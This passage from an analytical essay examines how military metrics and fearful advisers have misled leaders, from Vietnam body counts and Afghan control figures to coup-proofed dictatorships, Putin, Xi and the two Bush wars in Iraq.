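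MACV argued that the militias consisted largely of women, boys and old men who had few weapons and stayed near their villages. The CIA's analysts replied that militia members laid mines and booby traps that killed Americans, and that MACV included militia deaths in its body count. Counting these deaths while leaving living militia members out of estimates of enemy strength made the enemy's forces seem to shrink faster than they did. If an enemy with 300,000 soldiers and 120,000 militia members loses 60,000 soldiers and 30,000 militia members, it has lost 21 percent of its forces. A command that counts the militia deaths but leaves the militia out of the original total will calculate a loss of 30 percent.

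That September, the CIA's director, Richard Helms, gave in to the White House pressure that Rovner describes. The final estimate in November put the enemy's military strength at 223,000 to 248,000, listed political organizers separately, and gave no number for the militias. On 21 November Westmoreland said in Washington that the end was coming into view. Ten weeks later the enemy attacked cities and bases all over South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive.

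Regular units and guerrillas, whom the estimate included, made most of the attacks at Tet, so the omission of the militias doesn't explain the surprise. The optimism did more damage afterwards, when Americans who had heard that the enemy was weakening stopped believing the command.

Adams accused MACV of deliberate deception in *Harper's* in 1975. In 1982 a CBS documentary alleged a "conspiracy at the highest levels of American military intelligence." Westmoreland sued for $120 million. At the trial his former intelligence chief, General Joseph McChristian, testified that Westmoreland had held back a cable with higher figures because it would be a political bombshell. Westmoreland dropped the case in February 1985, shortly before it would have gone to the jury. CBS paid him nothing and said it had never meant to call him disloyal.

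So no court decided whether there had been a conspiracy, though the historian Edwin Moïse notes that the trial brought out a huge amount of information about the dispute. MACV had a reasonable case for listing the militias separately, but Abrams's cable shows he also wanted them left out because of how the total would look. That is gaming the metric, even if every published figure was defensible.

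### Afghanistan

In Afghanistan, American commanders measured control of territory and people. *Military Pressure and Body Counts in Afghanistan* (Schroden, 2019) quotes General John Nicholson, who said in 2017 that the most telling measure was the share of the population under government control. That share was then about two-thirds, and he wanted at least 80 percent.

The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an American watchdog, published the command's figures on government control every quarter. The government controlled or influenced 72 percent of districts in November 2015 but only 54 percent in October 2018, when about 64 percent of the population lived in areas it controlled or influenced. The command then stopped making the assessments and told SIGAR that they were of limited use for decisions. The assessments were partly subjective, but the command had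 considered them good enough until the figures failed to improve.

SIGAR also doubted the number of Afghan soldiers and police, because commanders could collect the pay of men who had deserted, died or never existed. In 2019 the Americans began counting only people whose identities they had verified with fingerprints and other records. The total fell by about 42,000 in one quarter, to roughly 272,000. Inflated numbers can make leaving a war look safe, as well as continuing it. In July 2021 President Biden defended his decision to withdraw by contrasting 300,000 Afghan troops with about 75,000 Taliban, and the government fell the next month. But he had already announced the withdrawal in April, and a lower number might not have changed his mind.

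SIGAR had interviewed hundreds of people involved in the war, and the *Washington Post* published many of the interviews in 2019 after suing for them. Bob Crowley, a retired colonel who had advised the command in 2013 and 2014, said that "every data point was altered to present the best picture possible." The interviewees were looking back on a war that had gone badly, and SIGAR had asked them what went wrong, so they may have exaggerated. But the falling troop numbers and the abandoned district assessments support at least part of what they said.

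A scholar writing in War on the Rocks points out that governments at war have a strong incentive to exaggerate progress, because public support depends partly on visible success. When voters can't see clear progress, they judge a war by its casualties. The Johnson administration tried to benefit from this by publishing enemy casualty figures.

### Central Command and Islamic State

In 2015 two people who worked on intelligence at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, accused its intelligence chiefs of making the campaign against Islamic State look too successful. The Pentagon's inspector general interviewed 120 witnesses and searched more than 17 million files. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) gives these conclusions:

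| Allegation | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Leaders falsified intelligence | Not upheld. Investigators found no product containing untrue facts or analysis |
| Leaders distorted intelligence | Not upheld. Investigators found no intentional or systematic distortion, but "some basis" for analysts' belief in it |
| Leaders suppressed intelligence | Not upheld, for lack of sufficient evidence |
| Leaders delayed intelligence for improper purposes | Not upheld, for lack of sufficient evidence |

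The investigators found no misconduct, but they criticized poor communication, unclear rules and a lack of feedback to analysts. Almost half the Central Command analysts who gave them an opinion thought their superiors were skewing intelligence in some way. In *Report of Investigation on Allegations Related to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products*, acting inspector general Glenn Fine (2017) told Congress that this belief was itself a significant problem.

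One manager had instructed an analyst "NEVER" to comment on certain actions by Iraqi units without confirmation from the forward headquarters, though he later softened this to "VERY SELDOM." As a result, some intelligence that the officers in the field hadn't confirmed was left out, though analysts could have included it with a caveat. American troops in the field were training and advising the Iraqi army, so a failure by the Iraqis reflected on the Americans too. Forrestal had complained of the same arrangement in Vietnam half a century earlier.

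Investigators compared the first and final versions of 140 intelligence products to look for a slant. Seven edits made the Iraqi forces look stronger and eight made them look weaker. From October 2014 to January 2015, more edits made Islamic State look weaker than stronger, but the investigators calculated a 13 percent risk that this difference was due to chance. The comparison couldn't detect anything that analysts had left out of their first drafts. The inspector general concluded that some analysts did censor themselves because they believed their leaders wanted a particular story.

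A Joint Task Force set up by three Republican House committee chairmen had reached a harsher interim conclusion in 2016. It found that management changes had led to intelligence products that conflicted with many senior analysts' judgements. It also called the command's intelligence "typically more optimistic than actual events warranted," as quoted by HSToday. The chairmen had political reasons to criticize a Democratic president's campaign. But the two inquiries partly answered different questions, because intelligence can be too optimistic without anyone intending it.

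### Iran's missiles in 2026

By early April 2026, five weeks into the war with Iran, the United States and Israel had hit more than 12,300 targets, according to Rediff's *US intel report counters Trump on Iran's missile capability* (2026). Like the body count, this number measured what the attackers had done, not what the enemy had left. On that subject, the administration's public claims differed widely from the intelligence that officials described to reporters:

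| Date in 2026 | Public claim | Intelligence reported for about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Trump on Iran's weapons factories and rocket launchers: "Very few remain" | About half the launchers intact |
| 8 April | Hegseth: Iran's military "combat-ineffective for years to come" | About half the ballistic missiles and launch systems intact |
| 6 May | Trump: Iran has "probably 18, 19 percent" of its missiles | About 70 percent of missiles and 75 percent of launchers left |

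The April estimates come from Ynet's *US intelligence* and from a CBS report relayed in Iran International's *Iran retains significant military capability* (2026). The May figures come from a *Washington Post* article about a confidential CIA analysis, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months* (2026).

The disagreement was partly about what to count. Israel Hayom (2026) reports that in early April the Israeli military considered only 20 to 25 percent of the launchers operational, because it treated those trapped in bombed tunnels as lost. The American estimate of about half included them. According to a CNN report carried by KQ2, the Pentagon cited the number of missiles Iran was firing. On 19 March Hegseth said attacks were down 90 percent. The drop benefited the troops under fire, but Iran could have been saving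 missiles or digging out launchers.

By May Iran had dug out many of its buried launchers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* article, reports that Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. American commanders had sealed many tunnel entrances without destroying what was inside, because they were saving some bunker-busting bombs for possible wars in Asia and had too few left. The American estimate of how many launchers Iran still had rose from half to three-quarters. Reopened tunnels can't fully explain the rise, because the earlier estimate already included buried launchers. Either Iran repaired or replaced some launchers, or the earlier estimate was too low.

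After American bombers struck the Fordo enrichment plant in June 2025, an early military intelligence assessment found that the entrance had collapsed but the underground structure had survived (Fortune, 2025). The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong" and claimed "total obliteration." A president who believed that claim would have had reason, eight months later, to overestimate what bombing other buried sites could achieve.

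It is less clear that anyone misled Trump about the results of the 2026 war. The CIA delivered its analysis to the White House, so on this point the advisers knew and told him. Trump may not have believed them, or he may have believed them but said something else in public, since he was negotiating with Iran and had reason to look confident. In December 1963, Robert McNamara gave the president a pessimistic account of Vietnam and a week later told a House subcommittee that most American troops might still leave by the end of 1965.

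The officials who described the intelligence were mostly anonymous, and the documents are secret. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command told a Senate hearing that the published numbers "are not accurate," Medill reports. But Lieutenant General James Adams said publicly that Iran still had thousands of missiles and drones, according to Ukranews. Trump responded to the reports by calling it "virtual treason" to suggest that Iran's military was doing well. Analysts who heard that may have become more reluctant to write such assessments.

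Even a correct count of missiles might have been the wrong number to watch. Analysts told the *Post* that cheap drones mattered more for controlling the strait, because one hit on a ship could be enough to stop insurers from covering tankers. Officials also said they had low confidence in an American estimate of 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026).

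### Are the numbers to blame?

In *Strategic Assessment in War* (1997), the political scientist Scott Gartner argues that wars produce more information than anyone can absorb, so leaders have to rely on a few numerical indicators and reconsider their strategy when these change sharply. In 1917, for instance, a surge in sinkings by German submarines helped persuade the British navy to gather merchant ships into convoys. Gartner's argument also explains why officials sometimes honestly disagree about how a battle went. An officer who counts enemy dead may see a victory where a politician who counts American dead sees a failure.

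In Vietnam, the command had plenty of numbers besides the body count. Another article in War on the Rocks describes dozens of reporting systems, and computers in Saigon that ran day and night, producing data that nobody knew how to interpret. The historian Gregory Daddis puts much of the blame on the army's failure to work out what progress would look like. According to HistoryNet's review of his book on the subject, the army tended to count what was easy to count, such as shells fired and ambushes set.

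*Embracing the Fog of War* (Connable 2012), a RAND study of Vietnam and Afghanistan, criticizes the practice of combining local numbers into national totals at a central headquarters. It proposes "contextual assessment", which keeps figures together with local explanations of what they mean. This would help a leader understand whether a district is quiet because the government controls it or because the Taliban do. But written explanations are harder to check than numbers, and an officer who wants to please his superiors can slant them just as easily.

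In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, tracking a number does no harm if nobody is rewarded for it. This supports the view that rewards are the main problem, but rewards are hard to remove in a war. If a president asks about the same number every week, officers will try to improve it even without a bonus.

Independent checks can discourage inflated reports. Suppose an officer gains 1 by inflating a report and loses 30 if inspectors catch him. If they reliably check one report in twenty, chosen at random, he loses 1.5 on average by cheating, which is more than he gains, so he does better to report honestly. The inspectors must not answer to the commander whose success they are measuring. Such checks can work for soldiers on a payroll, as the Afghan recount showed, and for villages that inspectors can visit. They would not have settled how many militia members the Viet Cong had or how many missiles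 Iran had underground.

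## Coup-proofing and what rulers learn about their armies

American officers who inflated a body count were mostly concerned about their careers, but officers who serve a dictator may fear for their lives. The dictator has good reason to fear them too. Between 1949 and 1980, plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states, and about half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups by 1970.

Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) defines the term as the actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup, and finds the same measures in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Rulers gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives or members of their own tribe or sect. They built a second army to balance the regular one, and had several security agencies watch the officers and each other. They also trained regular officers in the technical side of their work, and spent heavily on all of these measures.

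Caitlin Talmadge looked more closely at the armies themselves in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). She argues that rulers who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty, restrict realistic training, keep command decisions at the top and stop information from moving between units. Both authors mainly wanted to explain why such armies fight badly, but these measures also affect what a ruler knows about his army before he uses it.

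### How each measure hides the army's condition

A ruler who promotes friends may end up with commanders who judge an enemy poorly. In *War is Bad Advice*, a presentation of his doctoral research, Radtke (2014) gives the example of Abdel Hakim Amer, whom Egypt's president Nasser raised four ranks at once because they were friends. Amer was still in charge of the armed forces in 1967, when Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the first morning of the war. Before the war, he had assured Nasser that everything was in excellent order, according to Anwar Sadat's memoirs.

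A ruler who keeps a second army divides military knowledge as well as troops. Iraq's chief of staff said that the Republican Guard, the force that protected Saddam Hussein's regime, invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge. If so, Saddam went to war without asking the officer best placed to compare the whole army with its likely enemies. Syria gave its newest tanks first to units around Damascus, so the president could not reliably judge the condition of the troops on the border from that of the troops closest to him.

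Coup plotters have to talk to each other, so rulers restrict contact between officers. But a general who can't speak freely to the commander of the next division also can't find out whether that division has fuel. If each general reports only on his own troops, nobody below the ruler can notice that two reports conflict.

Secret police could in principle supply the missing information. Iraq's Military Security Service had about 5,000 people, enough for agents at every level of the armed forces, and Quinlivan notes that such agencies have their own channels to the leader. But they look for disloyalty, and an officer who complains that his tanks don't run can sound disloyal. In Syria, President Hafez al-Assad mostly communicated with his subordinates by calling them. According to his biographer, only three or four security chiefs were allowed to call him.

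Officers who survive a purge learn what is safe to report. Suppose 60 of 100 brigades are ready for war, and nine in ten commanders of the other 40 are too frightened to admit that their brigade isn't. The ruler hears that 96 brigades are ready. If he knows what share of commanders with unready brigades hide it, he can still work out how many brigades are ready, but he can't tell which 36 of the 96 reports are false.

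Fear can also stop a general from using what he knows. *Rulers and Generals*, a working paper by Kedziora and Stone (2009), models a general who has private information about whether conditions favour an attack. The ruler sees only the result, then decides whether to replace him. Suppose an attack would succeed 80 percent of the time, and the general values success at 1. If failure means early retirement, which he values at −1, he gains 0.6 on average by attacking. If it means execution, which he values at −10, he loses 1.2 on average, so he does not attack.

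A general is in the opposite position if the ruler already thinks he is worse than his likely replacements. He will lose his post unless he wins soon, so he attacks even when he knows conditions are bad. In both cases the ruler can learn nothing about conditions at the front from the general's actions. Kedziora and Stone think this is why an autocracy's first defeats can lead to a series of reckless gambles.

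### A weak army and a ruler who doesn't know it

Coup-proofing can weaken an army without causing a war, as long as the ruler knows how much weaker the army has become. Suppose it has cut his chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.25, and fighting would cause each side losses worth 0.1 of what is in dispute. If he knows this, he will accept any share above 0.15, and the opponent will concede up to 0.35, so they can settle. If he still thinks his chance is 0.5, he will insist on at least 0.4, which is more than the opponent will concede.

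A well-informed ruler with a bad army should therefore be cautious. But losing a war isn't by itself evidence that a ruler was misled, because he may have known the odds and gambled, or been attacked and had no choice. Only evidence of what he believed beforehand can show that he was misinformed, and few dictators leave records of this that historians can read.

### Why a dictator may want a less able vizier

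Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), named after the chief ministers of Muslim courts, explains why a ruler may avoid able people even when his life depends on their work. According to the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, it was the first formal model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence under autocracy.

In the model, a vizier who hears of a plot can stay loyal or join it. An able vizier is more dangerous because he is better at judging whether the plot will succeed. Suppose half of all plots would succeed if he joined. He gains 1 if he joins a plot that succeeds and loses 2 if he joins one that fails. A vizier who can't tell which plots will succeed would lose 0.5 on average by joining, so he stays loyal. One who judges plots correctly 90 percent of the time gains 0.7 on average by joining those that look promising, so he joins them, and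 45 percent of all plots succeed.

The dictator has to weigh this danger against the value of ability. If keeping power is worth 1 to him and an able vizier's work is worth 0.2, he should choose a mediocre vizier whenever the chance of a plot is above about 44 percent. Weak rulers with many enemies therefore have the most reason to employ mediocre advisers, even though they may also need good advice the most. If a mediocre vizier is as bad at judging foreign enemies as he is at judging plots, he misinforms the ruler out of ignorance, since viziers in this model don't flatter or lie.

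Quinlivan seems to contradict this when he lists expertise as one way to prevent coups. He argues that a well-trained officer knows how much force he would need to defeat the ruler's guard, so he is less likely to try, and that his careful planning gives the police more time to catch him. The two arguments may concern different people. A regular officer far from the capital who can judge the odds of a coup will mostly see that they are bad, but a vizier in the palace may have a good chance and know it. A dictator could then end up with competent colonels and a defence minister who can't assess what they tell him.

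Egorov and Sonin's model illustrates a motive but doesn't predict particular appointments. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a Moscow Times column by one of the two, calls it a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise forecasts.

### How agencies are connected

Tyler Jost, who also worked on the study of American meetings described earlier, argues in *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) that the arrangements that give a leader the best information also give officials the power to punish him. Because officials learn more and meet more often, they can embarrass or overthrow him. Leaders who fear their officials therefore accept worse advice.

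Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, reviews the book and sets out its classification. Jost sorts governments by whether the defence, diplomatic and intelligence agencies can reach the leader, and whether they share information with each other:

| Type | Agencies take part in the leader's decisions | Agencies can check each other's advice | Example |
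|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Yes | Yes | United States under Eisenhower |
| Siloed | Yes | No | Pakistan in 1999 |
| Fragmented | No | No | China in 1969 |

In a siloed system, a false claim can reach the leader without anyone else seeing it. In a fragmented system, officials have little reason to gather information because nobody will ask them for it. Jost names a fourth type, the dictatorial, but it is rare and he says little about it.

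He coded these arrangements in 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 and compared how their international crises ended. Leaders with integrated institutions achieved their aims more often than other leaders. The type of institution also predicted results better than whether the country was a democracy. He then examined decisions in China, India, Pakistan and the United States. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, kept military advisers at a distance and in 1962 escalated a border dispute with China that ended in India's defeat.

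Pakistan shows why a leader may still prefer to keep agencies apart. In 1999 its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, approved an operation in the Kargil mountains of Kashmir when he had no body that could test the army's claims. The operation failed, and Sharif has since said that the generals didn't tell him the full plan. The army overthrew him that October, so he had been right to fear it, but keeping his agencies apart didn't protect him from the bad plan or the coup.

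Jost measured success by whether a leader got what he wanted, which depends on luck as well as judgment. Leaders also choose their own institutions, so those who shut officials out may differ in other ways that lead to failure. Mastro adds that Jost's book treats officials as knowing the truth, when they are often as uncertain as the leader. She also notes that leaders may fit even good information to what they already believe.

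Radtke tested a narrower claim, that cronies around a dictator make conflict more likely. He collected data on 2,052 defence ministers who served between 1945 and 2000. To identify cronies, he checked reference books to see whether a minister was an old friend of the leader, had risen unusually fast, lacked relevant experience, owed his post to favouritism or had replaced someone removed for disloyalty. By this measure, about 10 percent of the yearly observations involved a crony.

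Radtke found that, among dictatorships, the odds of having a crony as minister were about 2.4 times as high where the ruler held the most personal power as where he held the least. Countries with crony ministers, or ministers who were later jailed or killed, also started more militarized disputes. A ruler's personal power no longer predicted disputes once Radtke accounted for cronies and purges, as Radtke would expect if bad advice linked personal power to disputes.

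These are preliminary dissertation results, and the effect on disputes is small. For a state much weaker than its opponent, a crony minister raised the chance of starting a dispute by about two in a thousand. The effect disappeared for states much stronger than their opponents, which fits the theory, because weak states have the most to lose from an adviser who overrates them. But the data don't include anything the ministers said. A reckless dictator might both choose cronies and start disputes, without the cronies misleading him.

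### Saddam Hussein in 2003

The best evidence of what a coup-proofed ruler believed comes from Iraq, because the American army captured Saddam Hussein's records. The Iraqi Perspectives Project, a study by Kevin Woods and colleagues for the US military, used hundreds of thousands of official documents and interviews with dozens of Saddam's ministers and commanders. It found an atmosphere of fear in which "the bearer of bad news was in almost every case punished severely" (quoted in Radtke).

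The interviewers heard a story about 1982, when the war with Iran was going badly and Saddam asked his ministers for frank advice. The health minister suggested that he step down temporarily to make peace possible. Saddam had him killed, and the other ministers then agreed that Saddam should stay. The official charge against the minister concerned a dangerous medicine, so the story may have been embellished, but it would still have affected other officials who believed it.

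Saddam gave command of the Special Republican Guard, the only troops he allowed inside Baghdad, to a cousin. A fellow officer explained after the war that the man wasn't clever enough to threaten the regime or brave enough to join anyone else's plot. The appointment closely fits Egorov and Sonin's account of rulers trading competence for loyalty. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and second cousin, complained after defecting in 1995 that ministers owed their posts to the president's whims and not to competence, though his own family ties to Saddam make him a doubtful witness on favouritism.

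In December 2002, Republican Guard commanders learned of a new plan to defend Baghdad from a series of rings around the city. Raad al-Hamdani, one of their most experienced generals, thought it made no sense. The Guard's chief of staff replied that Saddam had already approved it. During the invasion, Hamdani warned that the main American force was coming from the south through Karbala. The defence minister passed on Saddam's view that this was a trick and that the real attack would come from Jordan.

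As late as 30 March 2003, Saddam's secretary instructed the foreign ministry to tell France and Russia that Iraq was winning and would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal. Baghdad fell ten days later. The secretary's message is stronger evidence than the interviews, because he wrote it during the war for the regime's own use, while the captured generals had good reason to blame the defeat on Saddam.

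Officers' fear of Saddam doesn't explain all of his mistakes. He thought that France and Russia would restrain the United States, and that Americans wouldn't accept heavy casualties. In recordings of his meetings, he says such things first and senior officers agree. He also worried less about an invasion than a revolt, and kept bridges intact so that he could send troops south to put one down. An honest general might have corrected his view of the Republican Guard but would have known little about French policy.

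It is also unclear how much these errors contributed to the outbreak of war. George W. Bush chose to attack, and by March 2003 he was demanding that Saddam leave the country. Better advice might have persuaded Saddam to cooperate sooner with the weapons inspectors or to accept exile. But he had killed so many opponents that he may have feared exile as much as defeat, whatever he thought of his army.

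### Coup-proofed armies that fight well

Saddam's army had once done much better. In 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula, and by the following March Iraqi leaders were discussing the possibility of losing the war. Saddam then expanded the Republican Guard to 28 brigades, far too many to fill with people from his home town. The Guard began to recruit college students and competent officers from other backgrounds. In April 1988 Iraqi forces recaptured Faw in less than two days.

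Talmadge uses this change to argue that an army's performance depends on which practices the ruler adopts rather than on whether he is a dictator. North Vietnam's leaders had little fear of a coup and built an effective army. South Vietnam's leaders constantly feared one, and most of their divisions fought badly. The exception was the 1st Division, which promoted and trained its officers differently and fought well. Even during his reforms, Saddam kept loyal Guard units near the capital to protect himself.

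Coup-proofing therefore needn't ruin an army, but a ruler like Saddam may learn the truth about his army from defeat, too late to influence his decision to fight. Saddam invaded Iran in 1980 and loosened his controls only after years of fighting had shown him what was wrong. Once the Iranian danger passed, he removed some of his most successful generals.

Some rulers seek the truth from several separate agencies. Agencies that compete for a ruler's favour may expose each other's lies, as advisers with opposing biases do in Krishna and Morgan's model. This works best if the ruler rewards the one that turns out to be right. If all the agencies expect him to punish bad news, they may separately tell him the same comforting story, and he will trust it more than if he had heard it once.

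A ruler also has to believe what he hears. In June 1941, a Soviet source in the German air ministry reported that preparations to attack the Soviet Union were complete. Stalin wrote an obscenity on the report and called the source a disinformer. Germany invaded five days later. Stalin had killed many of his intelligence officers, but this warning and several others still reached him.

### Russia in February 2022

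Vladimir Putin also protected himself against his own forces. In 2016 he created a National Guard that answers directly to him and put his former bodyguard in charge. Several agencies share foreign intelligence work, and the FSB, the domestic security service, watches the army.

Public evidence shows that Putin's government expected a quick victory when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day Putin urged Ukrainian officers to take power from their government. On 26 February the state news agency RIA Novosti published and then withdrew an article, apparently prepared in advance, celebrating Ukraine's return to Russia. Riot police drove towards Kyiv in the first days as if they would soon be controlling crowds. By early April the Russians had retreated from the Kyiv area.

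There is also good evidence that Putin's top officials feared him. On 21 February, Russian television showed him asking them, one by one, whether to recognize two separatist regions of Ukraine as independent. The head of foreign intelligence, Sergei Naryshkin, stammered, gave the wrong answer and had to correct himself while Putin mocked him. But the meeting was staged and was about recognition, and it didn't show what Naryshkin had told Putin in private.

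The claim that advisers misled Putin comes mainly from his adversaries. In late March 2022 the White House said it had information that he felt misled by his military, and that his senior advisers were too afraid to tell him the truth. The head of Britain's signals intelligence agency said much the same. Neither government published its evidence, and both had an interest in causing distrust in Moscow. The Kremlin replied that the Americans didn't understand how Putin worked.

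The *Washington Post* later reported that the FSB had access to polls showing that most Ukrainians would regard Russian troops as occupiers. If so, either someone softened the findings or Putin discounted them. According to other reports, Putin arrested Sergei Beseda, the FSB general responsible for intelligence on Ukraine, for getting it wrong. But in 2025 Russia sent Beseda to Riyadh to negotiate with the Americans, so any disgrace probably didn't last.

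Honest error may explain part of the failure. American officials also expected Kyiv to fall quickly, and the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, who had no reason to fear Putin, admitted to senators that he had underestimated Ukraine's will to fight. Secrecy could explain more, since many Russian officers learned of the invasion too late to object. Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel, had to use a newspaper to warn three weeks before the invasion that Ukrainians would fight and that Russia couldn't win quickly.

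### China's purged commanders

China's leader, Xi Jinping, commands the armed forces through the Central Military Commission. In October 2022 he filled it with six officers. By late January 2026 only one of them was still in good standing:

| Officer | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Dismissed in October 2023 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Suspended in November 2024, later expelled |
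| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Expelled from the party in October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice chairman | Under investigation from January 2026 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | Under investigation from January 2026 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline | Promoted to vice chairman in October 2025 |

The authorities accused the dismissed officers of corruption or serious violations of discipline. The army's newspaper also accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of undermining Xi's authority over the armed forces. Outsiders can't tell whether Xi feared a plot, wanted to stop theft or was settling a quarrel between factions. Whatever his reason, other officers have learned that even Zhang Youxia, whose father fought alongside Xi's, wasn't safe.

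Drew Thompson, a former Pentagon official who had met Zhang, argued that Zhang's removal makes a mistaken war over Taiwan more likely. Zhang had fought against Vietnam, and Thompson thought he was the serving officer best able to tell Xi about the army's shortcomings and the human cost of a war. His replacement may lack both the experience and the courage to do that. This is an informed guess, since Thompson couldn't know what Zhang told Xi.

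China's history gives some support to the worry. Jost (2023) argues in *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* that Chinese leaders misjudged crises more often when they shut out their agencies or kept them apart from one another. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong shut out much of his bureaucracy. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards, and by October Chinese leaders were leaving Beijing because they feared a Soviet attack.

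Other analysts think the purges make Xi more cautious. New commanders need time to learn their jobs, and a ruler who has just removed five of his six top officers can hardly trust what they told him about the army. In 2023 the CIA's director, William Burns, said that Xi and his generals had doubts about whether they could conquer Taiwan, partly because of Russia's experience in Ukraine. The purges also suggest that Xi has a source of information besides his commanders, since discipline inspectors evidently told him about problems that commanders had hidden.

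Both views could be right at different times. Xi may now have a low opinion of his army and so be cautious, while the purges make future reports less reliable. According to Burns, Xi ordered the armed forces to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027. A newly promoted commander who has to report on that order knows that his predecessors were purged. He may seem to be confessing to failure or disobedience if he reports that his troops aren't ready. If he says they are ready, Xi may have no way to check except to send inspectors, who are trained to find stolen money and may not be able to judge whether a fleet can cross the strait under fire.

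## Leaders' experience and dependence on advisers

Leaders who know military and foreign affairs well can use that knowledge to check some of what advisers tell them. American presidential candidates who lack this knowledge often promise to appoint advisers who have it. The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argues in *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) that experienced advisers can't make up for a president's inexperience. Long experience can make advisers overconfident, and a president who knows less than they do may not notice.

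Saunders uses "experience" to mean knowledge of foreign policy itself, which leaders usually gain in earlier posts. Skill at running an organization doesn't count, because expertise rarely carries over between fields. Even chess masters, for example, struggle to read a board when the pieces are placed at random.

### How a leader's experience changes what he hears

An inexperienced president may follow every word of a war plan and still not know whether his advisers are right. A president who has worked on such plans can monitor his advisers better because he is more likely to notice what is missing.

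Advisers also prepare differently for an experienced president. Saunders cites the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who concluded that people criticize their own reasoning more when they have to justify it to someone powerful and well informed. Suppose a planner would lose standing if the president found a weak point in his plan, and he considers the extra work of finding it first one-fifth as bad as that loss. He does the work if the president would notice the weak point more than one time in five. A president who would notice it half the time therefore gets a plan that the planner has already checked, while one who would notice it one time in ten gets an unchecked plan. In the second case, the planner has no hidden aim and isn't afraid, but he doesn't know about the weak point because he had too little reason to look for it.

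Inexperience can also give advisers more control than the president intends. Economists who study delegation point out that an expert has little reason to gather information if his boss will use it to choose a policy the expert dislikes. The boss could promise to leave the decision to the expert, but the expert may not believe him. Steven Callander argued that this problem shrinks when policy is complicated, because a layman who hears the facts still lacks the expertise. In Saunders's account, advisers to an inexperienced president know that he can't take over the details, so they feel free to act as they think best.

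In the economic models, that freedom encourages experts to gather more information. Saunders instead expects advisers to gather less, or to study only the part of the problem they care about, because power tends to make people overconfident. For example, a defence department might study how to reach the enemy's capital and neglect the occupation. Her prediction is hard to disprove because both too little information and the wrong kind would fit it.

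An inexperienced president may also hear less disagreement. Dissent is most useful when it comes from an adviser with a strong reputation, but the president may keep such an adviser at a distance because a public clash would make the president look out of his depth. Saunders adds that advisers will make their proposals sound more certain to an inexperienced president because he may be less comfortable with unknown odds. She grants there is little evidence that experience makes people more comfortable with them.

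### The two Bushes and Iraq

Saunders illustrates her argument with the wars that George H. W. Bush and his son George W. Bush fought against Saddam Hussein. Both presidents were Republicans, and they shared several advisers.

| | 1991 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| President's earlier posts | UN ambassador, envoy to China, CIA director, vice president | Governor of Texas |
| Dick Cheney | Defence secretary | Vice president |
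| Colin Powell | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Secretary of state |
| Aim of the war | Drive Iraq out of Kuwait | Overthrow Saddam |

In October 1990 the elder Bush asked for a briefing on how to attack the Iraqi forces. Cheney and Powell first questioned the plan at length at the Pentagon and thought parts of it unwise. Cheney concluded that an attack with the troops then in place would be very risky, and that he had to explain this to the president step by step. Cheney had therefore already done much of the checking when Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, asked many questions of their own the next day and also decided that the army wasn't ready.

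The younger Bush came to office opposed to rebuilding other countries and chose advisers who agreed. His government therefore compared a small invasion with no invasion, and never seriously considered sending enough troops to run Iraq afterwards. Saunders traces several errors to his weak oversight:

- Nobody properly tested the assumption that the occupation would be easy. When Douglas Feith briefed Bush on postwar plans about two weeks before the invasion, Bush said little except that he wanted to know how they would deal with Iraq's military and intelligence services.
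- Bush accepted thin answers. The next day he asked General Tommy Franks about the aftermath, and Franks said there would be "lord mayors" in the major cities and towns. Bush seemed satisfied.
- Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld took control of postwar planning and fitted it to his goal of a leaner army. The government did little to prepare for things going badly.
- After the first setbacks, Bush put Paul Bremer in charge of Iraq with vague instructions and more ambitious aims, without the resources to achieve them.

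Bush asked Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, to confirm that a "humanitarian army" would follow the troops. The concern was sensible, but he phrased the question in a way that invited her to say yes. Powell had the standing to argue for caution, but Bush had chosen Rumsfeld partly as a counterweight to him. In January 2003 Bush asked Powell for his support and told him it was time to put his "war uniform on."

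In 1991, Cheney had supported the decision to leave Saddam in power. According to the journalist Peter Baker, Powell thought that Cheney's views hadn't changed much by 2003, but that Cheney no longer worked for a president who was sure of himself on foreign policy. Powell was Cheney's rival, so he is not a neutral witness.

### What two wars can and cannot show

The comparison shows that experienced advisers don't guarantee careful planning. It can't show how often inexperienced presidents plan badly, or how much of the difference between these two wars was due to experience. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made leaving Saddam in power seem more dangerous. The elder Bush also had an easier task, because driving an army out of Kuwait didn't require a plan for governing Iraq. Some of the advisers were different too. Rumsfeld, who dominated the postwar planning in 2003, wasn't in the elder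 Bush's cabinet, and Scowcroft was no longer national security adviser by 2003.

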